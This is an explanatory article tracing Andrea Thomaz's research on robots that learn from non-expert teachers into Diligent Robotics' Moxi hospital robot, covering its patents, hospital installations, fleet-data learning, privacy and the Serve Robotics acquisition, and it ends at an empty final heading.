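# Andrea Thomaz on bringing human-guided learning into Moxi, a commercial hospital robot

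## Thomaz's research on teachable robots and the company that grew from it

Andrea Thomaz is a roboticist who has spent most of her career studying how robots can learn new tasks from people who know nothing about robotics. She earned her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2006, then directed a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and later one at the University of Texas at Austin. She and Vivian Chu, her former doctoral student, founded Diligent Robotics, an Austin company that makes a hospital delivery robot called Moxi. Fortune (2022) dates the founding to 2016. The company changed owners in 2026.

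Moxi drives itself around a hospital and uses an arm with a gripper to pick up supplies and take them elsewhere, such as the corridor outside a patient's room. This description comes from *Diligent Robotics*, a company profile by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funded much of the research described below. The robot's loads include medications and wound dressings, according to Roberts (2022), in *Interview with Andrea Thomaz (co-founder of Diligent Robotics)*. Diligent promotes Moxi as a way to save nurses' time, citing a figure of 30 percent for the share they spend on logistical chores such as gathering supplies. By late 2022, the hospitals adopting Moxi included Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Shannon Medical Center in San Angelo, Texas. Automated Warehouse's trade listing, *Diligent Robotics*, lists "human-guided learning" as a feature and explains that Moxi learns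 from human teachers. The idea goes back to Thomaz's time as a graduate student.

### Designing the learner around the teacher

In her MIT thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that nobody could equip a robot in advance with everything it would need to know in a changing human environment, so its users would have to teach it. Standard machine learning suited untrained users badly because it relies on an expert to collect the training data, pick the features that matter, define the reward and decide when training is done, none of which they can do. Thomaz proposed to find out how people naturally teach and build the algorithm around that, an approach she named socially guided machine learning.

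Her main experiment was a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which players trained a simulated cook to bake a cake. The cook learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually raising its estimate of those that led to reward. Players gave the reward by dragging a bar up or down, and the algorithm treated each reward as feedback on what the cook had just done. But 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as advice about what to pick up next. Most players also gave much more praise than criticism.

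Thomaz then changed the game to fit the players and ran follow-up studies with about 200 people. She added a separate channel for guidance, and non-experts with this channel trained the cook better than those without it. She also made the cook look at the objects it might use before it acted, which improved the teaching. People gave less guidance when the cook had few options and more when it had many.

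At Georgia Tech, where she taught from 2007 to 2016, Thomaz worked with Cakmak on a question the thesis had left open, which was how much guidance a robot should ask a person for and what kind. By November 2014 she was making a practical case for teachable robots. In Popular Science's *Meet A Woman Who Trains Robots For A Living*, she said engineers would struggle to anticipate everything people might want from a robot, so her laboratory was trying to let end users do the teaching. Her example was a robot named Curi that learned to scoop pasta when someone dragged its arm through the motion. She mentioned hospitals as one place such robots could help.

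### From a demonstration to a skill

The general name for this kind of teaching is learning from demonstration. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, a textbook by Chernova and Thomaz (2014), defines it as learning a task policy from examples that a human teacher provides. A policy maps what the robot perceives to what it should do.

A person first demonstrates the task while the robot records its own arm positions and sensor readings. Software fits a model to these recordings to produce the policy. The robot then follows the policy, ideally even in situations the teacher never showed, since no one can demonstrate every case. The teacher watches and, where the result is wrong, gives more demonstrations or corrections, which the software uses to update the model.

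Chernova and Thomaz focus on teachers who know the job well but are not roboticists. These teachers run out of patience and give inconsistent examples, and most learning algorithms don't account for either. The book explains that they matter because only the people on the spot know the local customs a robot may have to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner needs little more than a flat floor, so one button is enough, but a robot that tidies a kitchen has to learn where the household keeps its dishes and which knife must never go in the dishwasher.

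Thomaz's group mostly used kinesthetic teaching, in which the teacher holds the robot's arm and guides it through the movement. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, list its advantages. The robot does not have to translate human movements into its own, the arm can perform every movement demonstrated, and the teacher needs no motion-capture equipment. They also name hospitals among the settings where the teacher will not be an expert.

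The usual method records the whole movement. Akgun, Thomaz and their co-authors compared it with keyframes, a few important arm positions that the robot later links together. The teacher says "New demonstration", moves the arm to each position and says "Record frame", then finishes with "End of demonstration". The robot doesn't record the movement between these positions. Software groups similar keyframes from several demonstrations, averages the positions in each group and draws a smooth path through the averages. The teacher can then ask the robot to perform the skill to see what it has learned.

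Thirty-four Georgia Tech students with no background in robotics or machine learning tried both methods on a robot called Simon. The tasks with a physical goal included closing a box and putting a block through a hole.

| Teaching method | Participants | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement recorded | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes, with editing of one's own demonstration | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
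| Keyframes, with editing of a ready-made skill that slightly fails | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Plain keyframes did worse than whole movements on these tasks, largely because people forgot to record the positions that would steer the arm around obstacles. For gestures such as a salute, two animation experts tended to prefer the keyframe versions, though the difference was statistically significant on only one of three scales. The last row is the most relevant to a commercial robot. People did best when they started from a skill that nearly worked and only had to fix it, but that condition always came last, when they had had the most practice, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

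### Combining a person's hints with the robot's own trials

Demonstrations take people's time, but a robot can practise by itself. In *Exploring Affordances Using Human-Guidance and Self-Exploration*, Chu and Thomaz (2015) tested ways to combine the two. They use "affordance" to mean the link between an action on an object and its effect. For example, a drawer is openable because pulling it in the right direction slides it out. Curi had to learn five affordances of four household objects: a bread box that opens, a pasta jar that can be pushed, a drawer that can be pushed or opened, and a lamp that lights when someone pulls its chain.

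In the first condition, the robot explored alone, making 100 attempts at each affordance over a grid of end positions for its hand, though a researcher had supplied the hand's starting point and angle. In the second, ten people new to the robot guided its arm for five or ten minutes per affordance, together producing 39 to 57 examples of each. The third condition combined the two. The software took each person's first demonstration, calculated the average hand position and how widely the demonstrations varied around it, and sent the robot to try nearby points. The robot took larger steps where the demonstrations varied more. This took 30 or 31 attempts per affordance.

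Fewer than half of the robot's solo attempts produced the effect. The share rose steeply when people guided the arm and stayed high when the robot explored around their demonstrations. The success rate is better evidence than the drop from 100 attempts to about 30, because the researchers set both of those numbers when they designed the search. Chu and Thomaz also trained models on the attempts from each condition and tested them against one another. The first results were positive and suggested that a model improves when the attempts cover more of the possible hand positions, but they left precision and recall, two standard measures of a model's accuracy, to later work. The fuller study, *Learning object affordances by leveraging the combination of human-guidance and self-exploration* (2016), covered 1,219 interactions and used as many objects and affordances as the earlier one. The combined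 approach was the most efficient and the most successful.

Chu explained the reasoning in an April 2017 Georgia Tech profile, *Vivian Chu Working to Provide Robots Basic Building Blocks for Cognition*. Adults nudge a playing child in the right direction, she said, and a robot could learn much faster with similar help from a person in the room than it could blindly. She was already interested in robots for care facilities. Thomaz and Sonia Chernova advised her dissertation, *Teaching robots about human environments* (Chu, 2018). It presented further ways for a person to guide a robot's exploration, as well as a model of affordances that combined sight, touch and sound.

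### Repairing a skill that fails

Thomaz moved to the University of Texas in January 2016. Her group there worked on what happens when a robot that has learned a task meets a situation the lesson did not cover. The teacher can repair the skill with another demonstration, called a corrective demonstration, instead of starting again.

In 2018 Gutierrez, Chu and colleagues, in *Incremental Task Modification via Corrective Demonstrations*, represented a task as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which step may follow which. A correction can change an existing step, add a new step or add a new arrow. The algorithm builds a candidate graph for each combination of these edits, fits it to the old and new demonstrations, and scores it with the Akaike information criterion:

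AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters in the model and L is the likelihood of the demonstrations under it. The method selects the model with the lowest score, so it keeps a new step only if the improvement in fit outweighs the added complexity. On a simulated block-sorting task, it selected the simplest adequate graph in every test.

The trial on a physical robot went much less well. The robot had learned to pour from an open pitcher into a mug and now faced a pitcher with its lid closed. The researchers recorded five demonstrations that included removing the lid, and cut the beginning off each to make five "open lid" lessons. They drew four lessons and four corrections from these recordings in every possible combination, which gave 25 datasets. The algorithm updated the task correctly in 4 of them, partly correctly in 9 and wrongly in 12.

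In five of the datasets, the corrections were the same recordings from which the researchers had cut the original lessons, and all four correct results came from these five. In the other 20, where one demonstration differed, no update was fully correct. The algorithm tended to mistake a slightly different arm movement for a new step. A person correcting a robot weeks after the first lesson will not reproduce the original movement exactly, so the experiment helps identify this obstacle but does little to remove it.

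The method was also slow, because it had to reconsider the whole task at each correction. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2018), by Gutierrez, Niekum, Elaine Short and Thomaz, offered a quicker procedure. When the robot fails, a person shows it the rest of the task from about that point. The software compares the new movement only with steps that could apply in the current situation, then retrains the matching step or adds a new one if none matches. This version used keyframes. The paper described a user study in which novices would pour from a pitcher and scoop food between bowls, but reported no results. *Learning from Corrective Demonstrations*, a three-page conference paper by Gutierrez, Short and colleagues, followed in March 2019.

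Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues at Tufts University later raised two objections to this line of work in *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills* (2021). They doubted that one corrective demonstration would change a learned step very much, and pointed out that the method could correct arm movements but not, for instance, a location or a direction of travel. They were presenting a rival system that takes spoken instructions, but their second objection matters for a robot that spends its day driving between departments. *SAIL* (Short, Allevato and Thomaz, 2019), from Thomaz's own group, added that people near a robot may not be able to demonstrate by hand safely, and that there may be no supervisor available to give it constant feedback.

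Both junior researchers were later named on Diligent's patents. Patent Leaderboard's *Reymundo GUTIERREZ* lists Gutierrez, Thomaz and Chu as inventors on two patents, issued in February 2024 and January 2025, which concern robots that learn skills combining navigation with manipulation. The shared names show that people moved from the laboratory to the company, but not whether any particular algorithm did.

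### The route to market

Public money paid for the research and the first steps towards a product. According to NSF, Thomaz received a research award in 2008 for work on humanoid social robots and, in 2010, a CAREER award, a grant for early-career faculty, to study socially guided machine learning. The CAREER award supported the 2015 experiment with Curi. After the grant ended, she and her team took part in I-Corps in 2015, an NSF programme that trains academic researchers to find out whether their work has customers. The company was previously called Diligent Droids.

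Two small-business grants came next, $225,000 in 2016 and $500,000 in 2017. In January 2018 True Ventures led a $2.1 million seed round. Thomaz told NSF that during the second grant the team spent six months working with three Austin hospitals. She said they built the company's core technology then, a form of interactive machine learning that gets robots working quickly in unfamiliar places, and that some of Diligent's first patents came out of it. She gave no figures for how quickly a robot could start work in a new hospital. In September 2018 *Diligent Robotics Brings Socially Intelligent Robots to Healthcare Teams*, an article from WNCG, her university research group, described the aim as technology that would support human workers without replacing them.

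Thomaz was still both a professor and a chief executive when she spoke at Carnegie Mellon University on March 29, 2019. According to the abstract of her talk, *Robots Learning from Human Teachers*, the first part covered her laboratory research on algorithms that model the teacher's attention, ways to combine demonstrations with simulation to waste less of people's time, and ways to reuse old tasks in new settings with a teacher's hints and corrections. The second part covered how Diligent was turning research on adapting to human environments into a commercial product. Moxi had entered beta trials in late 2018, and four Texas hospitals had hosted it by the time of the talk.

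## Teaching Moxi a task inside a working hospital

Thomaz made her two clearest statements about teaching Moxi before the robot was a commercial product. She told NSF that Diligent's robots could start work quickly in new settings because of interactive machine learning, in which the software learns by working with a person. Later, while Texas hospitals were trying out the prototype, she told the trade magazine American Healthcare Leader that teaching the robot was like a tennis coach showing a player how to swing a racquet. The magazine's writer introduced the comparison by claiming more broadly that the people who work with Moxi can teach it new skills. In her own words, Thomaz described how the robot is taught but didn't say who teaches it.

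The NSF remark is based on the Austin hospital tests, which used an earlier one-armed robot called Poli. According to WNCG, the first NSF grant funded these tests, not the second. Poli used a stored floor map to find the supply closet, where it assembled kits for delivery, and the team was also training it to find stands for IV lines and check maintenance stickers on equipment. Ackerman (2018), in *Diligent Robotics Bringing Autonomous Mobile Manipulation to Hospitals*, reported that the software had let the robot adapt its skills to different tasks in a new hospital, such as helping stock the shelves outside patients' rooms. Neither account gives the number of demonstrations Poli needed or its success rate.

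### The method in the patents

Diligent's patents describe in more detail how a robot like Moxi could learn a task. They fall into two families, or groups of related filings for the same invention. The earliest filings date from February 2017 in one family and February 2021 in the other. Trea's patent listing, *Diligent Robotics, Inc*, shows six US patents issued between October 2021 and January 2025. Four have the 2017 family's title, and two have the 2021 family's title.

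The 2017 family covers the basic procedure, outlined in the abstract of the European Patent Office's *Systems, Apparatus, and Methods for Robotic Learning and Execution of Skills* (2023). The robot obtains a representation of its surroundings, and its software identifies markers in it that each correspond to a physical object. The robot then collects sensor data from its arm, which the software uses to build a model of how the arm should move to interact with the objects. To carry out the task, the robot uses the model to generate a trajectory, the path the arm will follow this time.

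Keeping the model separate from the trajectory is useful in a hospital, where people keep moving things. A recorded arm path is right for one arrangement of robot and object. A model can capture how the arm should move relative to the object, so the software can calculate a new path whenever the arrangement changes.

The abstract does not mention a human teacher, but the patent's classification points to one. The patent office filed the invention under G05B 19/423, a code for machines that learn positions when someone grasps the tool and guides it, which is essentially kinesthetic teaching. A second European Patent Office entry under the same title (2023), for an application that Diligent split off from the original, also links to the laboratory. It cites two 2016 papers, one by Chu on learning from demonstration and human-guided exploration through touch, and one by Akgun and colleagues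 on learning actions and goals together. These citations connect the patents to the research more directly than the inventors' names do. Still, applicants often cite earlier work because their invention has to differ from it, so the citations don't show that Moxi runs the algorithms in those papers.

The 2021 family describes a more complete robot. According to the abstract in the European Patent Office's *Systems, Apparatuses, and Methods for Robotic Learning and Execution of Skills* (2023), it can learn from demonstrations, its own exploration and information that users enter, and it can choose between competing behaviours. It can also store trajectories and plans for reuse. This saves computation, but a stored arm movement is safe to reuse only if the robot first checks that the object is in the position the movement was planned for.

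The 2021 family also covers skills that combine navigation with manipulation. In a background passage quoted in Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Patent Issued for Systems, apparatuses, and methods for robotic learning* (2024), the inventors explained that a robot without an arm may need a person to handle the object at the pick-up or delivery point. To take an elevator, for example, the robot must stop within reach of the panel, press the button, move clear of people coming out and then drive in.

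All of this is evidence of what the inventors designed. A patent examiner checks that an invention is new and that a specialist could reproduce it from the description, but not whether the company uses it in a product or how often it works. The 2021 abstract also introduces most of its features with "in some embodiments", which makes them optional, so Moxi might use all of them or only a few.

### Finding the button again

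To see what a marker adds, suppose someone teaches the robot to press a wall button that opens a door. The robot measures positions in metres, first forward and then left from its own base. Its camera finds the button at (0.60, 0.10), and the software places a marker there. The teacher guides the fingertip to a point 5 cm in front of the button and records a keyframe at (0.55, 0.10). The abstracts don't mention keyframes, but Thomaz's laboratory used them, and they keep the arithmetic short.

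The software stores the keyframe as a distance from the marker:

offset = keyframe − marker = (0.55, 0.10) − (0.60, 0.10) = (−0.05, 0.00)

The next day the robot stops in a slightly different place, and the camera finds the button at (0.62, 0.13). The software adds the stored offset to the new marker position:

new keyframe = (0.62, 0.13) + (−0.05, 0.00) = (0.57, 0.13)

The fingertip is again 5 cm in front of the button. If the robot had replayed the original movement, the fingertip would have gone to (0.55, 0.10), which is 3.6 cm from the correct position (√(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036 m). With that error, the robot might still hit a large door plate, but it would miss a small elevator button.

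This calculation assumes that the robot faces the wall at the same angle on both days. If it stops at a different angle, the software also has to rotate the offset. Without this step, a 10-degree turn would put the fingertip almost 9 mm from the intended point. If the camera locates the button with a 1 cm error, the keyframe will also be off by 1 cm.

In 2018, after Diligent's early work with hospitals, Thomaz told Ackerman in *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* that the company had confirmed its expectation that navigation accurate to a millimetre "isn't solved". Her team was therefore developing ways to use vision to make the arm repeatedly accurate to a millimetre. The base would only have to bring the robot roughly to the right place, and the cameras would help correct the remaining error. Even stopping 2 degrees off the intended heading displaces a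 button 60 cm away by about 2 cm relative to the robot.

The prototype's hardware reflected this division. Diligent bought the mobile base from Fetch Robotics and used Fetch's software to plan routes and avoid obstacles. It added sensors that worked at different distances and resolutions, including a laser scanner and a depth camera for close range, because each hospital unit had turned out to be different. Thomaz said the robot could detect a failed grasp and try again. Ackerman watched a company video of the prototype picking items out of bins and cautioned that such videos show a robot at its best. Thomaz gave no measurements of the vision system's accuracy.

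She returned to the subject two years later, when hospitals were already using Moxi. In *A Conversation with Diligent Robotics Co-Founder Andrea Thomaz*, she told Leffler (2020) that small deliveries, which sound simple, take a whole algorithm to perceive each new environment and adjust the arm's motion to it. This resembles the procedure in the 2017 patents, though she did not mention them or explain how much of the adjustment came from a human demonstration.

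### Setting up the robot in a new hospital

In a 2022 interview with Olsen, *'A little bit sci-fi'*, Thomaz gave a fuller account of how an installation works. Diligent and the hospital's leaders start by listing the deliveries that take up staff time and deciding which to automate first. The choice depends on the patients and the building. A hospital with three towers and a pharmacy in only one of them may want medicines carried to the other two. An infusion clinic may care most about chemotherapy drugs, which the pharmacy mixes just before use and someone usually carries by hand.

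Diligent then maps the building and programs the robot. The map gives Moxi the positions of the walls, which it needs to plan a route. Anything else may move, so the software checks the surroundings 60 times a second for people walking past or a bed in the corridor. Mapping and programming take weeks, according to *Nurse’s Mechanical Helper*, a 2022 article based on a report in Wired, because the robot has to learn the elevators and room numbers as well as the corridors. Moxi also records the location, colour and shape of the objects it recognises.

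When Moxi first arrives, nursing leaders take it round the units and explain why the hospital wants it. Once the robot is ready to go live, it spends about two more weeks making practice deliveries, bringing staff water or candy and carrying notes between them. Thomaz described this period as a way for staff to try the robot when little was at stake, so they would be comfortable with it on the first real day. Staff do much of the learning at this point, and she did not describe them correcting Moxi's movements.

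Diligent Robotics' *Care is a team effort*, an undated product page from the pandemic, advertises the whole set-up process "in as little as 12 weeks", or nearly three months. The same page promises to make Moxi part of the team in "weeks, not months". The 12-week figure is the seller's best case and does not separate the time spent teaching or programming Moxi from the rest of the process. It also comes without a comparison to a robot that cannot learn from people, which would be the natural test of what Thomaz told NSF.

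According to the page, a hospital also needs no building work, only its existing Wi-Fi. Moxi therefore has to use doors and elevators designed for people, and Thomaz told Olsen that it uses its arm for this. Her emphasis had changed since 2018, when she told Ackerman that the arm let Moxi pick things up and drop them off without help at either end. In 2022 her example of the arm's use was pressing a button to open a door, and one of the robot's few spoken phrases was "I'm here for a pickup". If staff load and unload the robot, it needs far fewer arm skills, and many of them are variations on pressing a button. Diligent could then teach those skills during installation and rely less on nurses to teach Moxi afterwards.

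### From lab and pharmacy software to waypoints

The delivery software also became more general. Diligent had used separate software for lab deliveries and pharmacy deliveries. Thomaz told Olsen that experience in hospitals had shown this was unnecessary, and the company redesigned the software around waypoints, the places a hospital wants the robot to visit. Moxi can travel from any waypoint to any other.

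Her reason was that hospitals have different priorities and should be able to set their own. Writing separate software for each kind of delivery builds the company's guess about those priorities into the product, and each new kind may need more programming. With waypoints, delivering a blood sample and delivering a lunchbox are the same task with different endpoints. A hospital that sets up 20 waypoints has 20 × 19 = 380 possible one-way trips without anyone having to program or teach each one.

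Moxi's work had already changed quickly during the pandemic. In 2020 the robot was spending much of the day taking COVID test kits around hospitals and bringing the tests back to the lab, a job that Thomaz told Leffler the company had not anticipated. Moxi needs new destinations for a job like this, but not necessarily new arm movements.

This kind of flexibility comes from ordinary software design. Staff who send the robot to a new place, by kiosk or text message, are giving it an instruction rather than teaching it a skill in the sense used in learning from demonstration, because the robot can already do everything the trip requires.

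### Nurse, engineer or remote operator

The best evidence that hospital staff might teach Moxi is *Learning from People, Integrating Robots Into Unstructured Environments*, a Diligent Robotics post from about 2020. In its main example, Moxi has to take a gauze pad to room 429 but has never learned to pick one up, so it requests a lesson. A teacher shows it how to grasp the pad while it records the pad's weight, colour and sound. On later trips, Moxi can compare what it picks up with this record. If a white pad has the wrong weight, Moxi may have picked up several at once, or the hospital may have replaced the gauze with wound dressings.

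Diligent presented the gauze pad as a real situation Moxi had faced. The lesson closely resembles Chu's research on combining touch, sight and sound, and plausibly drew on it. But Diligent does not identify the teacher in the post, and it could have been a nurse or a member of the company's staff. Diligent ends the post by asking readers to imagine a robot that learns directly from the person it is helping, which suggests that this was still partly a hope.

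*Nurse's Mechanical Helper* describes the lesson in more detail. A person, identified only as "a human", moves Moxi's arm while speaking commands such as "start here", "go here" and "grab this", so that the software records each part of the movement. This is very close to the keyframe method that Akgun and colleagues tested in 2012. The article is good evidence that Diligent had brought the laboratory's style of teaching to Moxi, at least as the company explained it to reporters.

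Accounts of the everyday work of teaching Moxi suggest that Diligent's employees did it. A Diligent Robotics page advertised human-guided learning by promising that Moxi would learn more the more a hospital's staff used it, but it also said that Diligent's implementation team would add the hospital's workflows during set-up. The page's example of Moxi adapting to people was a change in where the robot delivered protective equipment and lab samples, which could be done with waypoints. Capital Factory's undated job advertisement, *Field Application Engineer*, assigns installation to a Diligent engineer who serves as the on-site expert and may travel half the time. Thomaz also said "we" when she told Olsen about mapping and programming the robot.

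None of these accounts shows a nurse demonstrating a new arm skill to the commercial robot. Nurses may have done so during the trials or in hospitals that nobody wrote about, but the only public evidence is the magazine's general claim and a story about an unnamed teacher. There is also reason to doubt that it was common, since demonstrations take time and hospitals buy Moxi to save nurses' time. An engineer can give the same lesson without taking a nurse away from patients.

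A remote operator could also teach a robot. When an operator takes control in a difficult situation, this produces a record of what to do, and engineers can train a model on such records. Thomaz did not mention remote operators in her interviews with Ackerman, Leffler or Olsen, so the interviews are not evidence that operators helped teach Moxi early on.

By 2026, Diligent was hiring engineers to teach the arm differently. Diligent Robotics' *ML Engineer, Manipulation* (2026) is a job advertisement, posted in March, for someone to build training datasets and models that turn what the robot perceives into actions. People may still supply the examples in those datasets, but the engineer decides which ones the model learns from and tests the result before it reaches a hospital. In her 2006 thesis, Thomaz had aimed to free robots from depending on such experts.

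## Learning from data gathered across many hospitals

A fleet of robots gathers most of its examples during routine work rather than from people deliberately demonstrating movements. Each Moxi records its deliveries, engineers train a model on the pooled recordings, and an update can then go to every robot. Recordings of a robot having trouble with a door in one hospital may therefore help robots with similar doors in another.

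Thomaz has discussed learning from data across hospitals mostly in company announcements and in general terms. In October 2025, when Diligent Robotics (2025) announced plans for Moxi 2.0, a new version of the robot, she said the company had collected "millions of examples of Moxi operating in dynamic human environments" and had built them into the new system. The number is plausible, because the robots were opening more than 200,000 doors a month by then. But according to the same announcement, the main AI model that would use the data was still in development. The details of how Diligent learns from its fleet come from Chu, machine learning lead Harjatin Baweja, and the company's job advertisements.

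### From a delivery to a software update

One of these advertisements, Diligent Robotics' *ML Engineer II, World Models*, lists the inputs as camera images, distance measurements from lidar (a laser scanner) or depth sensors, and the robot's own state. In early 2025 the fleet was producing several terabytes of performance data a week, according to Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries*. Baweja later put the rate at several terabytes a day and the total at almost 500 terabytes, in a case study that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published after Diligent changed owners in 2026. At 3 terabytes a day, 500 terabytes would take less than six months to collect, so either the daily rate is recent or Diligent keeps only part of what the robots record. In October 2025 the company expected the dataset to reach petabytes (thousands of terabytes) during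 2026.

Much of this data needs no labelling by hand. In imitation learning, each example pairs what the robot sensed with what it did next, so the recorded action serves as the label. In its simplest form, training looks for the policy π that minimises

loss = Σ (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

where oᵢ is what the robot sensed at moment i and aᵢ is the movement it then made. Diligent is also training a world model, which predicts what will happen around the robot in the near future. Here too the log supplies the answer, because the software can compare a prediction about the next two seconds with the recording of those two seconds.

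The weakness of this method is that the logs show what Moxi did, which may not be what it should have done. When Diligent Robotics (2026) began delivering Moxi 2.0 in August 2026, Thomaz said the first generation "often had to move conservatively" to stay safe in busy hallways. A model that copied the first generation's logs would learn the same caution.

Diligent Robotics' job description *ML Engineer II, Navigation* includes two remedies. The engineer filters the logs and balances the mix of situations, so that thousands of examples of empty corridors do not outweigh a few of crowded ones. The engineer then refines the policy with reinforcement learning in simulation, where the robot can try other movements without hitting anyone. Thomaz pointed to a difficulty with the second remedy in October 2025, when she said that interactive environments are the hardest to simulate. A simulated nurse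 can step aside only in the ways that a programmer or a model supplies.

People still supply some of the data the robots learn from. The manipulation job that Diligent Robotics advertised in March 2026 involves building datasets from the robots' logs and from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Operations staff help find failures, which the engineers use to decide what data to collect next. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that organises such help. A world model predicts the outcome of the robot's next actions, other software estimates whether that outcome would be abnormal, and a person corrects the robot when necessary. This is similar to the corrective demonstrations of Thomaz's laboratory, but there is no evidence that Diligent uses the system.

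Before a new model reaches a hospital, engineers have to shrink it to run on the robot's own computer and test it on recordings of difficult situations. Chu told Beretta (2025), in *AI-Hybrid Automation with a Deployed Mobile Manipulation Robot*, that Diligent first put robots into hospitals with conventional control software, which worked but was brittle. The company then used the data the robots collected to replace that software with learned models, one part at a time. If a learned part fails, the robot can fall back on the older version, which needs more remote support from staff.

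Diligent recruited people with experience of this kind of work. In late 2024 it set up an AI advisory board that included Jeannette Bohg of Stanford, Oliver Kroemer of Carnegie Mellon and Lerrel Pinto of New York University. In October 2025 it added Siddhartha Srinivasa of the University of Washington and Zhaoyin Jia, a specialist in robot perception, according to The Robot Report's *Diligent Robotics adds two members to AI advisory board* (2025). Both had worked at the self-driving car company Cruise, as had Diligent's chief technology officer, Rashed Haq. Thomaz said the board had already been of "tremendous value" but gave no example. The appointments and job advertisements are good evidence of what Diligent wants to do, but little evidence of how well its models work.

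### Patients and staff in the recordings

Moxi films hospital corridors all day, so it also films patients, visitors and staff. Baweja told AWS that Diligent blurs faces, as well as text in case the robot passes a whiteboard with a patient's name on it. He said the blurring is one part of a larger security strategy and that the company does it in accordance with its clients' contracts. The protection may therefore vary from one hospital to another.

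Blurring faces and text removes information that is useful for learning, including room signs, elevator labels and the faces that help show which way people are about to walk. It also leaves in other details, such as a time and a room number, that can point to a particular patient even when the face is hidden. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* listed sound among the cues Moxi used to navigate in 2022, but Baweja mentioned only images.

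The robots also keep records about employees. Staff unlock Moxi with their badges, and Chu told Beretta that this gives a hospital a record of who has handled a medication. She presented the record as a benefit, and it can help a pharmacy trace a missing drug, but it is also a form of workplace monitoring. None of these accounts covers how long Diligent keeps its recordings, whether the blurring happens before they leave the robot, or whether anyone outside the company has checked that the blurring works.

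### How often a fleet meets a rare event

The fleet has grown from 15 robots in early 2022 to about 100. It had passed one million deliveries by February 17, 2025, according to Diligent Robotics' *Not a Pilot, Not a Prototype* (2025), and 1.25 million by October 14, according to The Robot Report's *Diligent Robotics joins AgeTech Collaborative from AARP Accelerator Program* (2025). The increase between those dates is about 31,000 deliveries a month, close to the 30,000 Chu gave in August.

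In January 2026, Wessling (2026) still reported the total of over 1.25 million deliveries in *Serve Robotics to acquire hospital logistics provider Diligent Robotics*, along with a fleet of about 100 robots in more than 25 hospitals. That total was at least three months old by then. The newest total is the 1.3 million in the AWS case study. All these numbers come from the company, and they measure how much hospitals use Moxi, which could be just as high if the robot learned nothing.

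They do show why a fleet is useful for learning about unusual events. Divided among 100 robots, 1.25 million deliveries come to 12,500 each. Suppose something happens once in 10,000 deliveries:

average robot: 12,500 ÷ 10,000 = 1.25 times
whole fleet: 1,250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 125 times

If such events occur at random, about 29 percent of the robots will never have encountered one (e^−1.25 ≈ 0.29). A robot learning only from its own experience would usually have one example or none, while the pooled data would contain 125. The fleet also collects examples faster. At 200,000 doors a month, a problem that affects one opening in 10,000 occurs 20 times a month across the fleet, but only once every five months for the average robot.

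The calculation assumes that deliveries are independent of one another. That is reasonable for events that vary between deliveries, such as a visitor stepping out of a doorway, but wrong for fixed parts of a building, such as the doorway itself. The same robots encounter an unusual door every day, so 125 recordings of it are nearly the same example repeated 125 times. For building layouts, the sample size is about 25 hospitals. A feature found in one hospital in 50 has a 60 percent chance of being absent from all 25 (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60), however many deliveries the robots make there.

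Chu told Beretta that the team had expected to see every way of mounting a badge reader or door plate by the fifth or tenth hospital, but was still finding new ones at about the twenty-fifth. In one building, the plate that opens the door was directly below a hand sanitiser dispenser, so the team had to decide what Moxi should do if its arm set off the dispenser.

Adding hospitals would therefore help more than making more deliveries in the same ones, but growth has been slow. In October 2025 Diligent Robotics expected to double its number of hospitals every year and to have thousands of robots in service by 2030. Serve Robotics (2026), its new owner, reported two new hospitals and seven contract extensions in the first half of 2026. The extensions suggest that existing customers are satisfied, but they don't provide data from new buildings.

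Each new site still needs its own set-up. Chu said it takes six to eight weeks to get a hospital running, while Diligent advertised 12 weeks during the pandemic. The two figures may not cover the same steps, so the difference is weak evidence that fleet data has shortened the work. Besides the mapping and programming, someone has to deal with gaps in the network, which Chu said surprised her in buildings full of advanced equipment. The March 2026 advertisement for a manipulation engineer lists "minimal special-case engineering" at each site as a goal.

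### Sidewalk robots and hospital robots

Serve Robotics runs delivery robots on city sidewalks, mostly carrying restaurant food. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was buying Diligent for $29 million, plus up to $5.3 million if Diligent reached certain milestones, and it has since completed the purchase. As of August 2026, Thomaz was still chief executive of Diligent, now a subsidiary of Serve.

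Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, argued that the two fleets would help each other. Serve had grown from 100 robots to 2,000 in a year, and he told Wessling that its models, infrastructure and manufacturing experience could help Diligent do the same. Diligent's hospital robots would in turn supply data that Serve can't collect on sidewalks. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Kashani wrote that the goal is to build, "over time", a single autonomy system and a single pool of data for robots indoors and out.

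Some of this is likely to work. Both kinds of robot have to predict where pedestrians will walk, and both companies need the same systems for storing recordings, training models and sending out updates. But Serve's robots have no arm, so their data contains no examples of pressing an elevator button or opening a door, the skills that set Moxi apart. Hospital corridors also contain beds and wheelchairs and give a robot less room to go around them. Kashani said only that Serve's success in cities would "hopefully" help Moxi. To test the idea, the companies could train one model on hospital data alone and another on both kinds, then compare them in a hospital that supplied no training data to either. They have not published such a comparison.

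Serve Robotics' money may matter to Diligent sooner than the shared data. Serve spent $20.3 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026, more than two-thirds of what it agreed to pay for Diligent. It also lost $64.1 million that quarter and lowered its revenue forecast for the year because of weak demand through Uber Eats, though it had about $240 million in cash and securities. Serve now combines indoor and outdoor robots in its reported totals, which no longer show how many Moxis are working.

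### Moxi 2.0 and the missing measure of improvement

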